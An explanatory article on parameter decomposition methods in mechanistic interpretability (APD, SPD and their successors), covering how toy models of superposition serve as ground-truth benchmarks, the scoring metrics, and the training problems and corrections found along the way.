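# Developing parameter decomposition on toy models first: APD, SPD and the move to language models

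## Splitting a network's parameters into mechanisms, and why the work began on toy models

Parameter decomposition methods split a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, into a sum of parts. Researchers hope that each part does one job and that any single input needs only a few of them. The methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines the numbers inside a network to recover the algorithms it has learned. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Three of its five authors, by then at Goodfire, an interpretability company, published Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) in June 2025. The researchers developed both methods on toy models, which are very small networks with artificial tasks. They thought they already knew how these networks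 worked inside.

### Weights, activations and features

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, then usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The weights stay fixed after training, but these lists of numbers, called activations, change with the input. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a plain-language account of SPD, compares the weights to a program's source code and the activations to its runtime variables.

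A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about basketball". Nobody has a satisfactory definition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025), the APD paper, discusses problems with three proposals. The first, any function of the input, would include "cat or car". The second, any property that people can interpret, would exclude concepts that humans lack. The third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, defines the contents of one network by the contents of another. In practice, researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations.

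A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than *d* features if their directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, the small unwanted effect of one feature on another. For example, five directions of length 1 can be evenly spaced around a plane, so that neighbours are 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour's direction gives 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, though the neighbour is absent. The network can remove an error of that size by subtracting a threshold and letting ReLU set the negative result to zero. If several features are present together, their errors can add up to more than the threshold, so superposition is useful only when most features are absent from most inputs. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural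 Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, computing *m* features in superposition takes at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons. For a million features, that is a few thousand neurons, give or take a constant factor.

### Why the obvious units fail, and what came before weights

Single neurons make poor units of explanation partly because, in superposition, one neuron can help represent many unrelated features. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, are also poor units because a head can do several jobs or share one job with other heads. Some representations span more than one layer. As Braun and colleagues point out, a neuron-by-neuron account of a network would still be perfectly accurate. But it would be far too long, and each entry would mix several things.

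Before 2025, the most popular way to split a network into parts was sparse dictionary learning, which decomposes activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations at one layer as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder works similarly, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can replace the layer's computation. Researchers have found thousands of interpretable concepts with these tools, but the APD paper lists several faults that it attributes to decomposing activations.

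One problem is feature splitting. A larger dictionary yields more latents with narrower meanings, and the method doesn't determine how large the dictionary should be. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), which introduced SPD's successor VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition), describes the extreme case of a transcoder with one latent for each training example, which memorises the data without explaining anything. Another problem is reconstruction error. The same paper cites a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The patched model performed about as well as GPT-4 had after a tenth of its pretraining compute.

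Treating latents as separate units also fails to explain feature geometry. In one dictionary, for example, the latent for Einstein points in a similar direction to the latents for physics, Germany and famous people. Braun and colleagues suggest that the Einstein latent points partly in the "physics" direction because the network applies its physics mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction. This is a conjecture about large models, and none of the early toy experiments tests it.

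It is debatable how serious these faults are. Goodfire grants that newer kinds of dictionary reduce feature splitting. The remaining complaint is that a transcoder replaces the layer with a different sort of function, so even a good account of its latents does not show which weights to edit to change a behaviour.

### Three criteria and a count of bits

APD first flattens all the network's matrices into one long vector, with an entry for every weight. A parameter component, or part of the network, is another vector of the same length, so it can cover pieces of many neurons, heads and layers at once. The mechanisms, the pieces of computation that each do one job, should lie somewhere between the zero vector, which does nothing, and the full vector, which does everything the network does. The APD paper gives the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. On inputs where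 the network uses this fact, changing the weights along the component that holds it should change the output. On all other inputs, deleting the component should make no difference.

Any vector splits into a sum in endlessly many ways, so the method needs a standard for a good split. Braun and colleagues set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** on any given input, as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's output.
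- **Simplicity:** each component uses as little machinery as possible. The measure is rank, added up over the network's matrices. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output, and a rank-two matrix is a sum of two such pieces.

Minimality and simplicity both come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the shortest. Suppose there are *C* components. Naming an active one takes log₂ *C* bits, and recording how strongly each of its rank-one pieces acts takes α bits per piece. The cost of describing what the network does on one input is then

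(number of active components) × log₂ *C* + α × (total rank of the active components).

The first term rewards minimality and the second rewards simplicity. With 1,024 components and α set to 8, two active rank-one components take 36 bits in total, while merging them into one rank-two component takes 26. On an input that needs only one of the two, the separate version takes 18 bits and the merged version still takes 26. Merging therefore saves bits overall when the two pieces usually act together.

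When α is zero, merging components is always favoured, so the whole network becomes a single component. As α grows, components break up until all have rank one. The criteria therefore determine the number of mechanisms only once a researcher has chosen a level of resolution by setting α.

### Why the parts should not split without end

The APD paper's main argument that its approach avoids feature splitting is a thought experiment about a hidden layer that only applies a linear map in *d* dimensions, such as a rotation. The layer performs the same single step on every input. A transcoder trained on it can keep improving its sparsity by adding latents that are each tuned to a smaller set of inputs. Parameter decomposition should settle on one *d*-dimensional component, because adding more would stop the components from summing to the layer's weights.

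For example, the identity map on a plane returns every input unchanged. One could try to split it into eight rank-one matrices, each of which reads one of eight evenly spaced directions of length 1 and writes it back. On an input along the third direction, the third matrix alone gives the exact answer, so a sparse dictionary would score well with these matrices. But the eight matrices add up to four times the identity. Dividing each by four corrects the sum, but the third matrix alone then returns only a quarter of the right output. No scaling lets these matrices both sum to the identity and give the right output one at a time.

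Faithfulness alone leaves a loophole, because a ninth component equal to minus three times the identity can be added to the eight full-size matrices. The sum is then correct, and one narrow piece still suffices on each of the eight directions. Braun and colleagues describe the general form in an appendix, where one last component makes up the difference between the network and any set of vectors, however unrelated to it. They therefore also require that the components an input does not need can be removed wholly or partly, in any combination. The ninth component fails this test, because leaving half of it in place beside the third matrix turns an output that should be 1 into −0.5. In the VPD paper, Braun and colleagues call this requirement the key reason why splitting does not occur, which seems the better statement of the argument.

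There is some evidence that it works. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, inserted a two-dimensional identity matrix into the middle of a toy model, and SPD represented it with two rank-one pieces, leaving the spare pieces at negligible size. On the language model that VPD decomposed in 2026, the number of pieces in use stayed roughly flat when the number available rose eightfold, whereas transcoders used more latents as their dictionary grew.

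### Starting where the answer is known

A decomposition method run on a language model always returns a list of parts, but nobody has an independent list to compare it with. Researchers can check that the chosen parts reproduce the model's output. A correct decomposition must pass this check, but an incorrect one can pass it too, as the VPD paper acknowledges. A toy model with five features and two hidden dimensions allows a stricter test, because the number of mechanisms and the direction of each are known beforehand. Knowing this can also rule out a method before anyone runs it. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, finds at most two pieces in a matrix of rank two, so it cannot recover five mechanisms. Goodfire calls models with known mechanisms "essential for validating" a decomposition method.

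The amount of computation APD requires was another reason to start with toy models. Each APD component has as many entries as the whole network, and in the worst case the memory needed grows with the square of the network's size. Using ten thousand components for a network of 28 million weights would mean storing 280 billion numbers, whereas the weight matrix of the five-feature toy model has ten entries. APD also needed a lot of tuning, and therefore many runs, before it found the right answer. When Apollo Research announced the method, it judged the prototype too sensitive to its settings to be useful on large language models.

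Errors are also easier to detect and trace to a cause in small models. APD's components on the five-feature toy pointed in the right directions but were about a tenth too short, an error called shrinkage. The researchers could recognise this because they knew the correct length, and they could then ask which part of the training objective caused it. In a language model they wouldn't know the correct length, so they couldn't tell that a component was a tenth too short.

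The weakness of testing on toy models is that the same people choose the method and the test. The early toy models have sparse, independent features and mechanisms that add together in the weights, and the method assumes this same structure. Success on them shows that the method can find such structure where it exists. Braun and colleagues call the assumption that mechanisms add together in the weights "parameter linearity". They point to theoretical constructions that satisfy it, but leave open whether real networks do.

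On the toy models, SPD used a single number, how strongly the activations matched a given piece, to predict whether an input needed that piece. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, observe that in a phrase such as "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" this gives both occurrences of "bank" the same score, though the second probably matters more to what follows. The earlier toys had no word order, so they could not have exposed the problem. The SPD experiments also grouped rank-one pieces into full components without an algorithm, which was possible because the right groups were known in advance. A toy model also may not do what its designers intended. Jai Bhagat and three co-authors argued in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) that one of APD's test models did not contain the phenomenon it was named after.

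A small toy model can also make a method look less promising than it is. APD was easier to tune on the larger toy models than on the smallest, and its developers suspected that five features represented in only two dimensions interfere with each other unusually badly. A researcher who tested APD only on the smallest model might have abandoned it because of a problem that lessens as models grow.

APD appeared in January 2025 and SPD in June 2025, both with results on toy models only. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to transformers, first to a toy attention model and then, on two sentences, to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. VPD followed in May 2026 with results on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. In September 2026, *Weights Read and Write Features* described training parameter decompositions on models as large as Qwen-3-8b, which has about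 eight billion parameters.

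## Building toy models with a known right answer and scoring a decomposition against it

Researchers can get a network whose mechanisms are known in advance by writing the weights by hand, or by training it on a task so simple that they can work out the mechanisms from the weights. Braun and colleagues wrote one network by hand. Its inputs are a number between 0 and 5 and four on/off switches, one for each of four trigonometric functions, and it outputs the sum of the functions that are switched on. Each function has its own ten neurons, spread over two layers, so the right decomposition is unambiguous. But no neuron is used for more than one function, which makes the network an unrealistic test in the most important respect. For their other toy models, the researchers trained the networks and inferred the mechanisms, with varying success.

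### Five features in a plane

The simplest trained model comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). The network is trained to copy its input x through a bottleneck, and its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The matrix W compresses the list of features x into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ expands the result to the original size, and the bias b adds a constant to each output before the ReLU. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. In the version used to test decomposition methods, five features share two dimensions, and each feature is present in 5% of inputs with a value between 0 and 1. After training, the five columns often form a regular pentagon.

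The right answer can be checked by hand. If the columns have length 1, a bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours, while columns two steps apart overlap by −0.809. With the features at full strength, the outputs for features 1 to 5 are:

| Features present | Output of the whole network | Output without the absent features' columns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
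| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is present, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. (A real network can raise this to 1 by lengthening every column to about 1.2 and adjusting the bias.) Removing the other four columns changes nothing, so column 1 alone produces the output. Braun and colleagues therefore define each feature's mechanism as a matrix containing that feature's column of W and zeros elsewhere. The five matrices add up to W, each has rank one, and an input seems to need only the matrices of the features it contains.

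The last row of the table is an exception. Features 1 and 3 push each other's outputs below zero, while their overlaps with feature 2 add up to 0.618. After the bias, the network's only output is a false 0.309 for feature 2. Removing column 2 removes this output, so column 2 matters on an input that doesn't contain its feature. The ground truth is therefore approximate, and even a perfect decomposition would sometimes fail an ablation test. Such failures are uncommon because, at these probabilities, only about one non-empty input in ten contains two or more features, and neighbouring pairs don't cause the problem.

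A column is not necessarily a mechanism, either. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) catalogues solutions for six features in two dimensions. In one family of solutions, five columns form a pentagon and the sixth is left over. If the sixth column is short enough, it can point in any direction without changing the loss, the error that training minimises. Counting columns would give six mechanisms, though only five columns do anything useful.

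Researchers also use a larger version with 40 features in 10 dimensions. It has more features per dimension than the pentagon, but higher-dimensional spaces have more room for nearly perpendicular directions. The root-mean-square overlap between two columns is 0.61 in the pentagon and can be as low as 0.28 in the larger model. This is consistent with APD having been easier to tune on the larger model.

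### An identity matrix, shared neurons and several layers

Bushnaq and colleagues made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix between W and Wᵀ. This leaves the network's behaviour unchanged but adds a mechanism that is needed on practically every input, whereas each column of W is needed for only one feature. The small version should decompose into seven rank-one subcomponents, five for W and two for the identity, and the large version into 40 for W and 10 for the identity. A method prone to feature splitting would instead break the identity into many narrow pieces. In the small version, any two perpendicular directions can make up the identity, so researchers can check only that its two subcomponents add up to the identity and switch on together.

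In these models the network copies its input. The toy model of compressed computation instead has to calculate *y* = *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 inputs between −1 and 1, with only 50 neurons. Each input is nonzero 1% of the time. A fixed random matrix first spreads the 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection, which carries the input around the layer and adds it to the layer's output, supplies the *x*, so the neurons have to supply ReLU(*x*). The trained network treats all 100 functions about equally and does better than it would by giving 50 of them a neuron each and ignoring the rest. This suggested that it spreads each function over several shared neurons.

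The expected decomposition had one mechanism per function, each taking one input and feeding many neurons. This was reasonably clear for the matrix leading into the neurons. For the matrix leading out of them, Bushnaq and colleagues were originally unsure whether to expect 100 separate mechanisms or a single one of rank 50, so the "known" answer was partly a guess. APD and SPD later decomposed that matrix differently.

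The last models spread the same task over several layers. One has 25 neurons in each of two layers, and another has 17 in each of three layers and computes 102 functions. No single layer contains any function's whole mechanism, so these models test whether a method can find a component that spans layers. Each piece SPD learns belongs to a single matrix, so SPD can succeed only if the right pieces in different layers are active for the same input.

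Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, pointed out a gap at the bottom of this ladder. In the five-feature model, the features share dimensions but the mechanisms share no weights, because each weight belongs to one column. That seems unlikely in a real network. Their own method, L3D, splits up gradients instead of the weights themselves. A gradient here records how changing each weight would move the output for one input towards the output for another, randomly chosen input. They tested it on the five-feature model and on three new ones:

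- Ten inputs pass through five hidden dimensions, and each of the ten outputs is a different weighted sum of the inputs. Mechanisms now share weights. The true coefficients are known, and those recovered from the decomposition matched them well (*r*² = 0.92).
- Thirty inputs come in six groups of five that are always present or absent together, so the expected answer is six mechanisms of rank five. Rank-one pieces reconstructed the gradients nearly as well, however, so the test says little about whether L3D can identify a mechanism's rank.
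- A network with four hidden layers squares each of five inputs, which makes the effect of changing a weight less predictable from its gradient.

L3D left 19% of the gradient unexplained on the five-feature model, 6.4% on the weighted sums and 32% on the squares. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the 19% to interference, and much of the 32% to a setting that allowed less than one component per input on average. These figures can't be compared with the scores for APD and SPD, which measure something else.

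### What the scores can and can't detect

For models built around a matrix W, Braun and colleagues compare each true column with the learned components. They measure direction with the mean max cosine similarity, which takes the highest cosine similarity between each feature's true column and the components' columns for that feature, then averages across features. A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. They measure size with the mean L2 ratio, which divides the length of each best-matching column by the length of the true one and averages the results. Components that point in exactly the right direction but are a tenth too short score 1.0 for direction and 0.9 for size, so the two scores distinguish shrinkage from a wrong direction.

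Both scores can be perfect even when a method has separated nothing. If it returns all of W as a single component, every column matches and both scores are 1.0, because each comparison looks at one column of a component and disregards the others. This is mostly not a problem for rank-one components, because all the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along one line and no two directions in a pentagon do. APD's components can have higher rank, so for APD the scores mean little unless someone also looks at the components. Splitting is easier to detect. If a method divides a column into two equal halves, the direction score stays at 1.0 but the size score drops to 0.5.

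The compressed-computation model needs a different measure because its mechanisms share neurons. A neuron's contribution to a function is how strongly it reads the function's input multiplied by how strongly it writes to the function's output. For example, a neuron that reads input 7 at 0.5 and writes to output 7 at 0.8 contributes 0.4. Each function thus has a profile of 50 numbers, one per neuron, which researchers calculate once from the original weights and once from the matching component. Braun and colleagues do not want the two profiles to match perfectly, because the original includes interference from other functions that a good component should leave out. It is therefore hard to say how closely they should match. In SPD's version of the measure, the profile combines one piece of the input matrix with the whole output matrix, so it can't show whether SPD divided the output matrix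 correctly.

Those scores compare weights, but Braun and colleagues also tested behaviour. They switched on only input 42 and ran the network 10,000 times, deleting a different random half of the components each time. In some runs they kept the component responsible for input 42, and in others they deleted it. If the decomposition is right, the output should barely change when that component is kept and collapse when it is deleted. They then repeated the test on ordinary training inputs and measured the squared difference from the original network's output. The test can expose a component that also carries part of a second function, since deleting it will cause an error whenever the second function's input is present. Interference also causes some error, though, and the test alone can't distinguish between the two causes.

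All of these measures compare a decomposition with the trained network, and none of them checks whether the network does what its designers think it does.

### How the compressed-computation model misled its makers

Braun and colleagues suspected from the start that this model's solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, and they coined the name "compressed computation" to avoid claiming that the two were the same. Jai Bhagat, Sara Molas Medina, Giorgi Giglemiani and Stefan Heimersheim (who also co-wrote the APD paper) investigated this suspicion in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*.

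They traced the problem to the random matrix that spreads 100 inputs over 1,000 dimensions. Its directions are only nearly perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03, so the residual connection returns each input with a little of the other 99 mixed in. The neurons can lower the training loss by correcting this. The designers intended them to compute ReLU(*x*), but their actual task is ReLU(*x*) + M*x*, where the mixing matrix M compensates for the leakage.

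Ignoring a function costs an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is present, so the solution that ignores half of them costs about 0.083 per function. The trained network reached about 0.06. Bhagat and colleagues found that this advantage came from M:

- When they set M to zero, the trained network no longer beat 0.083.
- When they made M gradually larger, the loss fell almost in proportion at first, then rose again once M was too large.
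- When they trained a network with M and then continued training without it, the loss immediately jumped to 0.083 or above. This rules out the idea that M merely helps training to find a good solution that would also work without it.

The weights support a similar conclusion, since the directions that the neurons read and write lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space determined by M. Bhagat and colleagues also built weights from M by a standard factorisation, with no training, and these beat 0.083 too, though by less than the trained network did. They did not fully work out the network's algorithm, hence the "probably" in their title, but I see no good way to reconcile the original reading with the three experiments.

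The choice of 1,000 dimensions may have introduced the flaw. Braun and colleagues chose that width because the trained network beat the one-neuron-per-function solution there. Bhagat and colleagues later noticed that this width gives M close to the strength that minimizes the loss. They call the match a coincidence, but choosing a width because the network does well there would tend to produce such a match.

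The critique does limited damage to the benchmark. A decomposition can still match the network's own neuron profiles, and it would do so whether or not the network computed in superposition. But passing the test no longer shows that a method has separated 100 functions computed by 50 neurons. The expected answer of one mechanism per function is also less secure, because some of the weights serve M, which mixes all the inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues kept the model in their tests of SPD and cited the critique in a footnote.

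In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) presented a repaired version in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual connection, and with it M, but the network went back to computing half the functions and ignoring the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error instead of the square, an idea from Lucius Bushnaq. Suppose a network can either get one function right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.7. The squared errors add up to 1 and 0.98, but the fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48. The new loss therefore favours sharing neurons among all the functions. The trained network computed all 100 about equally well, and the best solution without superposition had a loss about 26 times as high.

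Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network does it. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 such sets. The output matrix approximately reverses the input matrix, so it recovers each input's function from that input's neurons. When they moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the largest output was always the second input's function. They could also rebuild the network from the list of sets and three numbers, with a loss only 13% higher than the original's. They don't fully understand the remaining differences between individual weights.

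*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), which studies how such networks read out their features, describes the dispute the same way, saying that the original model mostly exploited the mixing term and that the repaired one does compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on the repaired model. The right answer for its input matrix seems clear, with one column per function, but it is still debatable whether the output matrix should count as one mechanism or a hundred.

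## Running APD and SPD on the toy models and correcting what went wrong

APD learns its components by gradient descent, taking between 10,000 and 200,000 small steps on the toy models. Each step begins by running the original network on a batch of inputs and estimating how much every component matters to the output. The direct way to find out would be to delete components in every possible combination and rerun the network each time, which would take far too long. Braun and colleagues use gradients instead. The gradient of an output lists how fast that output changes as each weight changes. Multiplying it entry by entry with a component and adding up the products gives an estimate of what deleting the component would do. The attribution of component Pᵢ combines these estimates over all the outputs fₒ:

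Aᵢ(x) = √( mean over outputs of (∇fₒ(x) · Pᵢ)² )

This takes a separate backward pass through the network for each output, so 100 of them for the compressed-computation model.

APD then selects the components with the highest attributions. A researcher sets *k*, the average number to select per input. The selection runs across the whole batch, so an input with three features can take three components while an empty input takes none. On the five-feature model *k* was 0.211, which gave a batch of 2,048 inputs 432 selections to share. The network then runs a second time, and on each input the sum of the selected components replaces the original weights. Three losses drive the training:

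- **Faithfulness:** the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all the components.
- **Minimality:** the difference between the original output and the output of the second run.
- **Simplicity:** the sum of |λ|^p over the singular values λ of the selected components, with p at 0.9 or 1. Singular values are the strengths of the rank-one pieces that make up a matrix. Rank itself counts the nonzero ones, but a count jumps between whole numbers and gives gradient descent nothing to follow.

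For the compressed-computation models, the researchers added a fourth loss term that compares activations inside the network, because components can produce the right output through a different computation.

### Short, dead and double components

APD's components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns but were clearly too short. On the five-feature model, they had a mean cosine similarity of 0.998 with the true columns, but only 0.893 of their length. With 40 features, the cosine similarity was 0.996 and the length ratio was 0.935.

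The simplicity loss can produce this shrinkage because it is lower for small components as well as for low-rank ones. Suppose a component that should have length 1 has length *s*, giving an error of (1 − *s*)² and a simplicity penalty of 0.2*s*. Their sum is lowest at *s* = 0.9. Other components must then supply the missing tenth, because all the components together must add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues suspected a trade-off of this sort, made worse by interference in the small model.

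Some components died, meaning that no training input activated them anymore. Braun and colleagues allowed for this by using spare components: 50 for 40 features, 130 for the 100 functions of the one-layer model and 200 for the two-layer model. Other components carried part of a second function as well as their own. Because of this, when the researchers deleted random halves of the components from the compressed-computation model, the errors fell into two clusters. The two-layer model had more components that carried part of a second function.

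Much of the trouble came from *k*, the average number of components APD selects per input. In the compressed-computation model an input contains one active function on average, so *k* = 1 gives a batch of 256 inputs as many selections as it has active functions on average. The number of active functions varies by about 16 between batches, so nearly half of all batches have more functions than selections, and training then favours components that carry two functions each. Braun and colleagues chose *k* = 1.28, which allows about 327 selections and is almost always enough. But a typical batch then has some 70 selections too many, which APD must still use, and it spread parts of some functions over several components. On the two-layer model, restricting each component to rank one in each matrix almost completely removed both the merging and the spreading, because a rank-one matrix has no room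 for two of these functions.

The toy models were a favourable case for choosing *k*, since anyone can calculate how many features an average input contains. Even so, the values in the paper are not simply that number:

| Model | Features present per input, on average | *k* |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written functions | 0.2 | 0.2217 |
| Five features, two dimensions | 0.25 | 0.211 |
| 40 features, ten dimensions | 2 | 1 |
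| Compressed computation | 1 | 1.28 |

Nobody knows what belongs in the middle column for a language model. The hand-written network has the least disputable right answer, but it was among the hardest to decompose. Small changes in settings led to very different results, and Braun and colleagues describe the decomposition they show as cherry-picked. Even in that decomposition, some weights ended up in the wrong component.

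Gradient attributions can also be wrong. Suppose one component feeds +1 into a neuron and another feeds −2. The total is −1, so ReLU outputs zero. A small change to either component leaves the output at zero, so both attributions are zero. Yet deleting the second component would raise the output to 1. If APD selects the wrong components because of such errors, the minimality loss trains them to reproduce the target model's output.

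### Random ablations in place of estimates

Bushnaq and colleagues built the rank-one restriction into SPD, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents UᵢVᵢᵀ, where Vᵢ is the direction a subcomponent reads from and Uᵢ the direction it writes to. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which superposition requires. Since every subcomponent has rank one and lies in one matrix, SPD needs no simplicity loss and so avoids the pressure towards short components that this loss created.

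A small neural network for each subcomponent replaces the attributions and *k*. It receives a single number, the match between the layer's activations and Vᵢ, and predicts the subcomponent's causal importance gᵢ. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ, with rᵢ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

A subcomponent with importance 1 always keeps its full size, while one with importance 0 may keep any fraction of it. For example, when only feature 1 is present in the five-feature model, the bias cancels the neighbouring column's overlap. Shrinking that column by any amount leaves the output the same, so 0 is the correct importance for it. Giving column 1 an importance of 0 would be wrong, because almost every random mask would then reduce the output for feature 1.

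Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. Here W′ stands for the weights after masking, *r* for one set of random draws, *N* for the number of weights, *L* for the number of matrices, *S* for the number of random draws per step, and D for a measure of the difference between two outputs:

- **Faithfulness:** (1/N) Σ (W − Σᵢ UᵢVᵢᵀ)², added up over every entry of every matrix.
- **Stochastic reconstruction:** (1/S) Σᵣ D( f(x | W′(r)), f(x | W) ), with all the matrices masked at once.
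- **Layerwise stochastic reconstruction:** (1/LS) Σₗ Σᵣ D( f(x | W¹, …, W′ˡ(r), …, Wᴸ), f(x | W) ), with one matrix masked at a time.
- **Importance minimality:** Σ |gᵢ(x)|^p over all the subcomponents.

Of SPD's four losses, the first has a weight of 1 and the others have weights β₁, β₂ and β₃. Without the last loss, the small networks could predict an importance of 1 for every component, and nothing would be ablated. The layerwise loss is included because masking every matrix at once gives a noisy signal. One random draw of the masks per training step was enough.

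SPD's reconstruction losses are computed on real ablations, including partial ones, whereas APD relied on a linear estimate. The losses grew out of a check on finished decompositions, and Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, suggested training on an early version of that check. The random masks also help with dead components. APD's minimality loss corrected only the selected components, but in SPD a subcomponent with importance 0 is still partly present in almost every run. Christensen and Smith point out that it can therefore still receive a training signal and become active again.

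Importance values can shrink too, but this does less harm. A value of 0.95 only means that SPD may remove up to 5% of a subcomponent, and the subcomponent's own length is unaffected. Splitting a necessary subcomponent in two doubles the importance penalty, even with p = 2, because both halves are still necessary and each has an importance near 1. In a sparse dictionary, by contrast, replacing one latent of strength 1 with two of strength 0.5 reduces a squared penalty from 1 to 0.5.

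Christensen and Smith added a loss computed with every mask set exactly to its importance value, and found that it helped training converge. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training on such a loss makes almost perfect reconstruction under those masks trivial to achieve, so it no longer indicates a faithful decomposition. Anyone who adds this loss should judge the decomposition by its reconstruction under other masks.

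### Scores, harder models and memory

SPD's mean cosine similarity was 1.000 on both superposition models, and its length ratios were 0.993 with five features and 1.010 with 40. Shrinkage nearly disappeared even though the interference in these models was the same as before, which suggests that APD's simplicity loss had been the main cause. The evidence isn't conclusive, because SPD also changed several other things.

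On the versions with an identity matrix in the middle, APD failed to find the expected mechanisms. SPD again scored 1.000 for direction, with length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. In the small version, only the seven expected subcomponents were more than negligible in size.

Results were more mixed on the models with several layers. APD had struggled with anything deeper than two layers. SPD decomposed the three-layer network and found, for each of the 102 functions, subcomponents in different layers that were important for the same input. But the results on the two- and three-layer models depended on the random seed, the arbitrary starting point of a training run. On the two-layer model, the neuron contributions were also systematically a little too large, and Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain why. The three-layer run needed larger importance networks, with 128 hidden neurons each instead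 of 16.

For the one-layer model, SPD stores about a sixtieth as many numbers as APD. The model's input matrix connects 1,000 dimensions to 50 neurons and its output matrix connects them back, which makes 100,000 weights to decompose. A full-rank APD component has an entry for each weight, so 130 components take 13 million numbers. An SPD subcomponent is stored as two vectors with 1,000 + 50 numbers in total, so 100 subcomponents in each of the two matrices take 210,000. The 200 importance networks have 49 parameters each and add fewer than 10,000.

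The gap widens as the network grows. If a network becomes ten times as wide and needs ten times as many parts, it has 100 times as many weights. APD's storage grows a thousandfold, while SPD's grows a hundredfold and so stays at about twice the size of the network. However, SPD's layerwise loss requires a run of the network for every matrix, and its subcomponents must still be clustered into full components afterwards.

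### One hundred parts or one

Both methods split the input matrix of the one-layer model into 100 parts, one per function. For SPD, the close match between parts and functions is better evidence than the count, because it had exactly 100 subcomponents available there. The methods gave different results for the output matrix. APD split it into 100 parts as well, while SPD used 50 of its 100 subcomponents, many of which were active even when the input contained a single function. Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted these 50 as one rank-50 mechanism that writes out whatever the neurons have computed. They judged APD's answer incorrect and attributed it to a poor choice of *k*.

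In SPD's decomposition, every input with any active function needs the shared output mechanism plus one component for each active function. This averages 1.63 components per input, while APD's setting allowed 1.28, which supports the diagnosis.

Some of the other evidence in the SPD paper is weaker than it looks. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that SPD's neuron contributions match the original network more closely than APD's and show less shrinkage. But APD's figures multiply a component's share of the input matrix by its share of the output matrix, while SPD's use the whole output matrix. If both of APD's shares are 10% too small, their product is 19% too small, whereas the same error in SPD's one share makes its figure only 10% too small. They also cite agreement with a theory of computation in superposition that was unpublished at the time.

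The earlier example of eight directions in a plane gives a better argument. The input matrix reads from 1,000 dimensions, where 100 inputs can have almost orthogonal directions. The output matrix reads from only 50 neurons, so the 100 patterns of neuron activity must overlap. If 100 rank-one pieces could each turn one pattern into the right output alone, they would add up to roughly twice the output matrix. Pieces that add up to the matrix itself therefore each supply, on average, only half of what their function needs, and no ReLU follows the output matrix to correct the difference.

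SPD itself could produce something like APD's answer, however. Bushnaq and colleagues varied β₃, the weight on importance minimality, and switched on one input at a time:

- When β₃ was too low, a single input activated many subcomponents of the input matrix.
- When it was about right, each input activated one subcomponent of the input matrix, with an importance near 1, and the output matrix used 50 subcomponents.
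- When it was too high, the output matrix split into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per function. Importance values that should have been 1 fell far below it, and the reconstruction losses rose.

The third result came largely from a mathematical bug. SPD clips the output of each importance network to lie between 0 and 1. Clipping leaves no slope for gradient descent to follow outside that range, so Bushnaq and colleagues let values below zero leak through at a hundredth of their size. They reasoned that a slightly negative mask should do no harm if the subcomponent has no effect on the output. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that negative masks made training unstable. When they kept the masks at zero or above and used the leak only to calculate gradients, most of the splitting disappeared, which makes it less credible that 100 parts is the right answer at a finer resolution.

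Low importance values together with poor reconstruction therefore suggest that β₃ is too high. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that at least some subcomponents reach an importance of 1 on most inputs, and that the reconstruction error is no larger than interference could explain. They say β₃ needs much less precise tuning than *k*. It still has to be set for each model. Their values ranged from 0.003 on the five-feature model to 0.000005 on the three-layer one, although differences in p account for some of that range.

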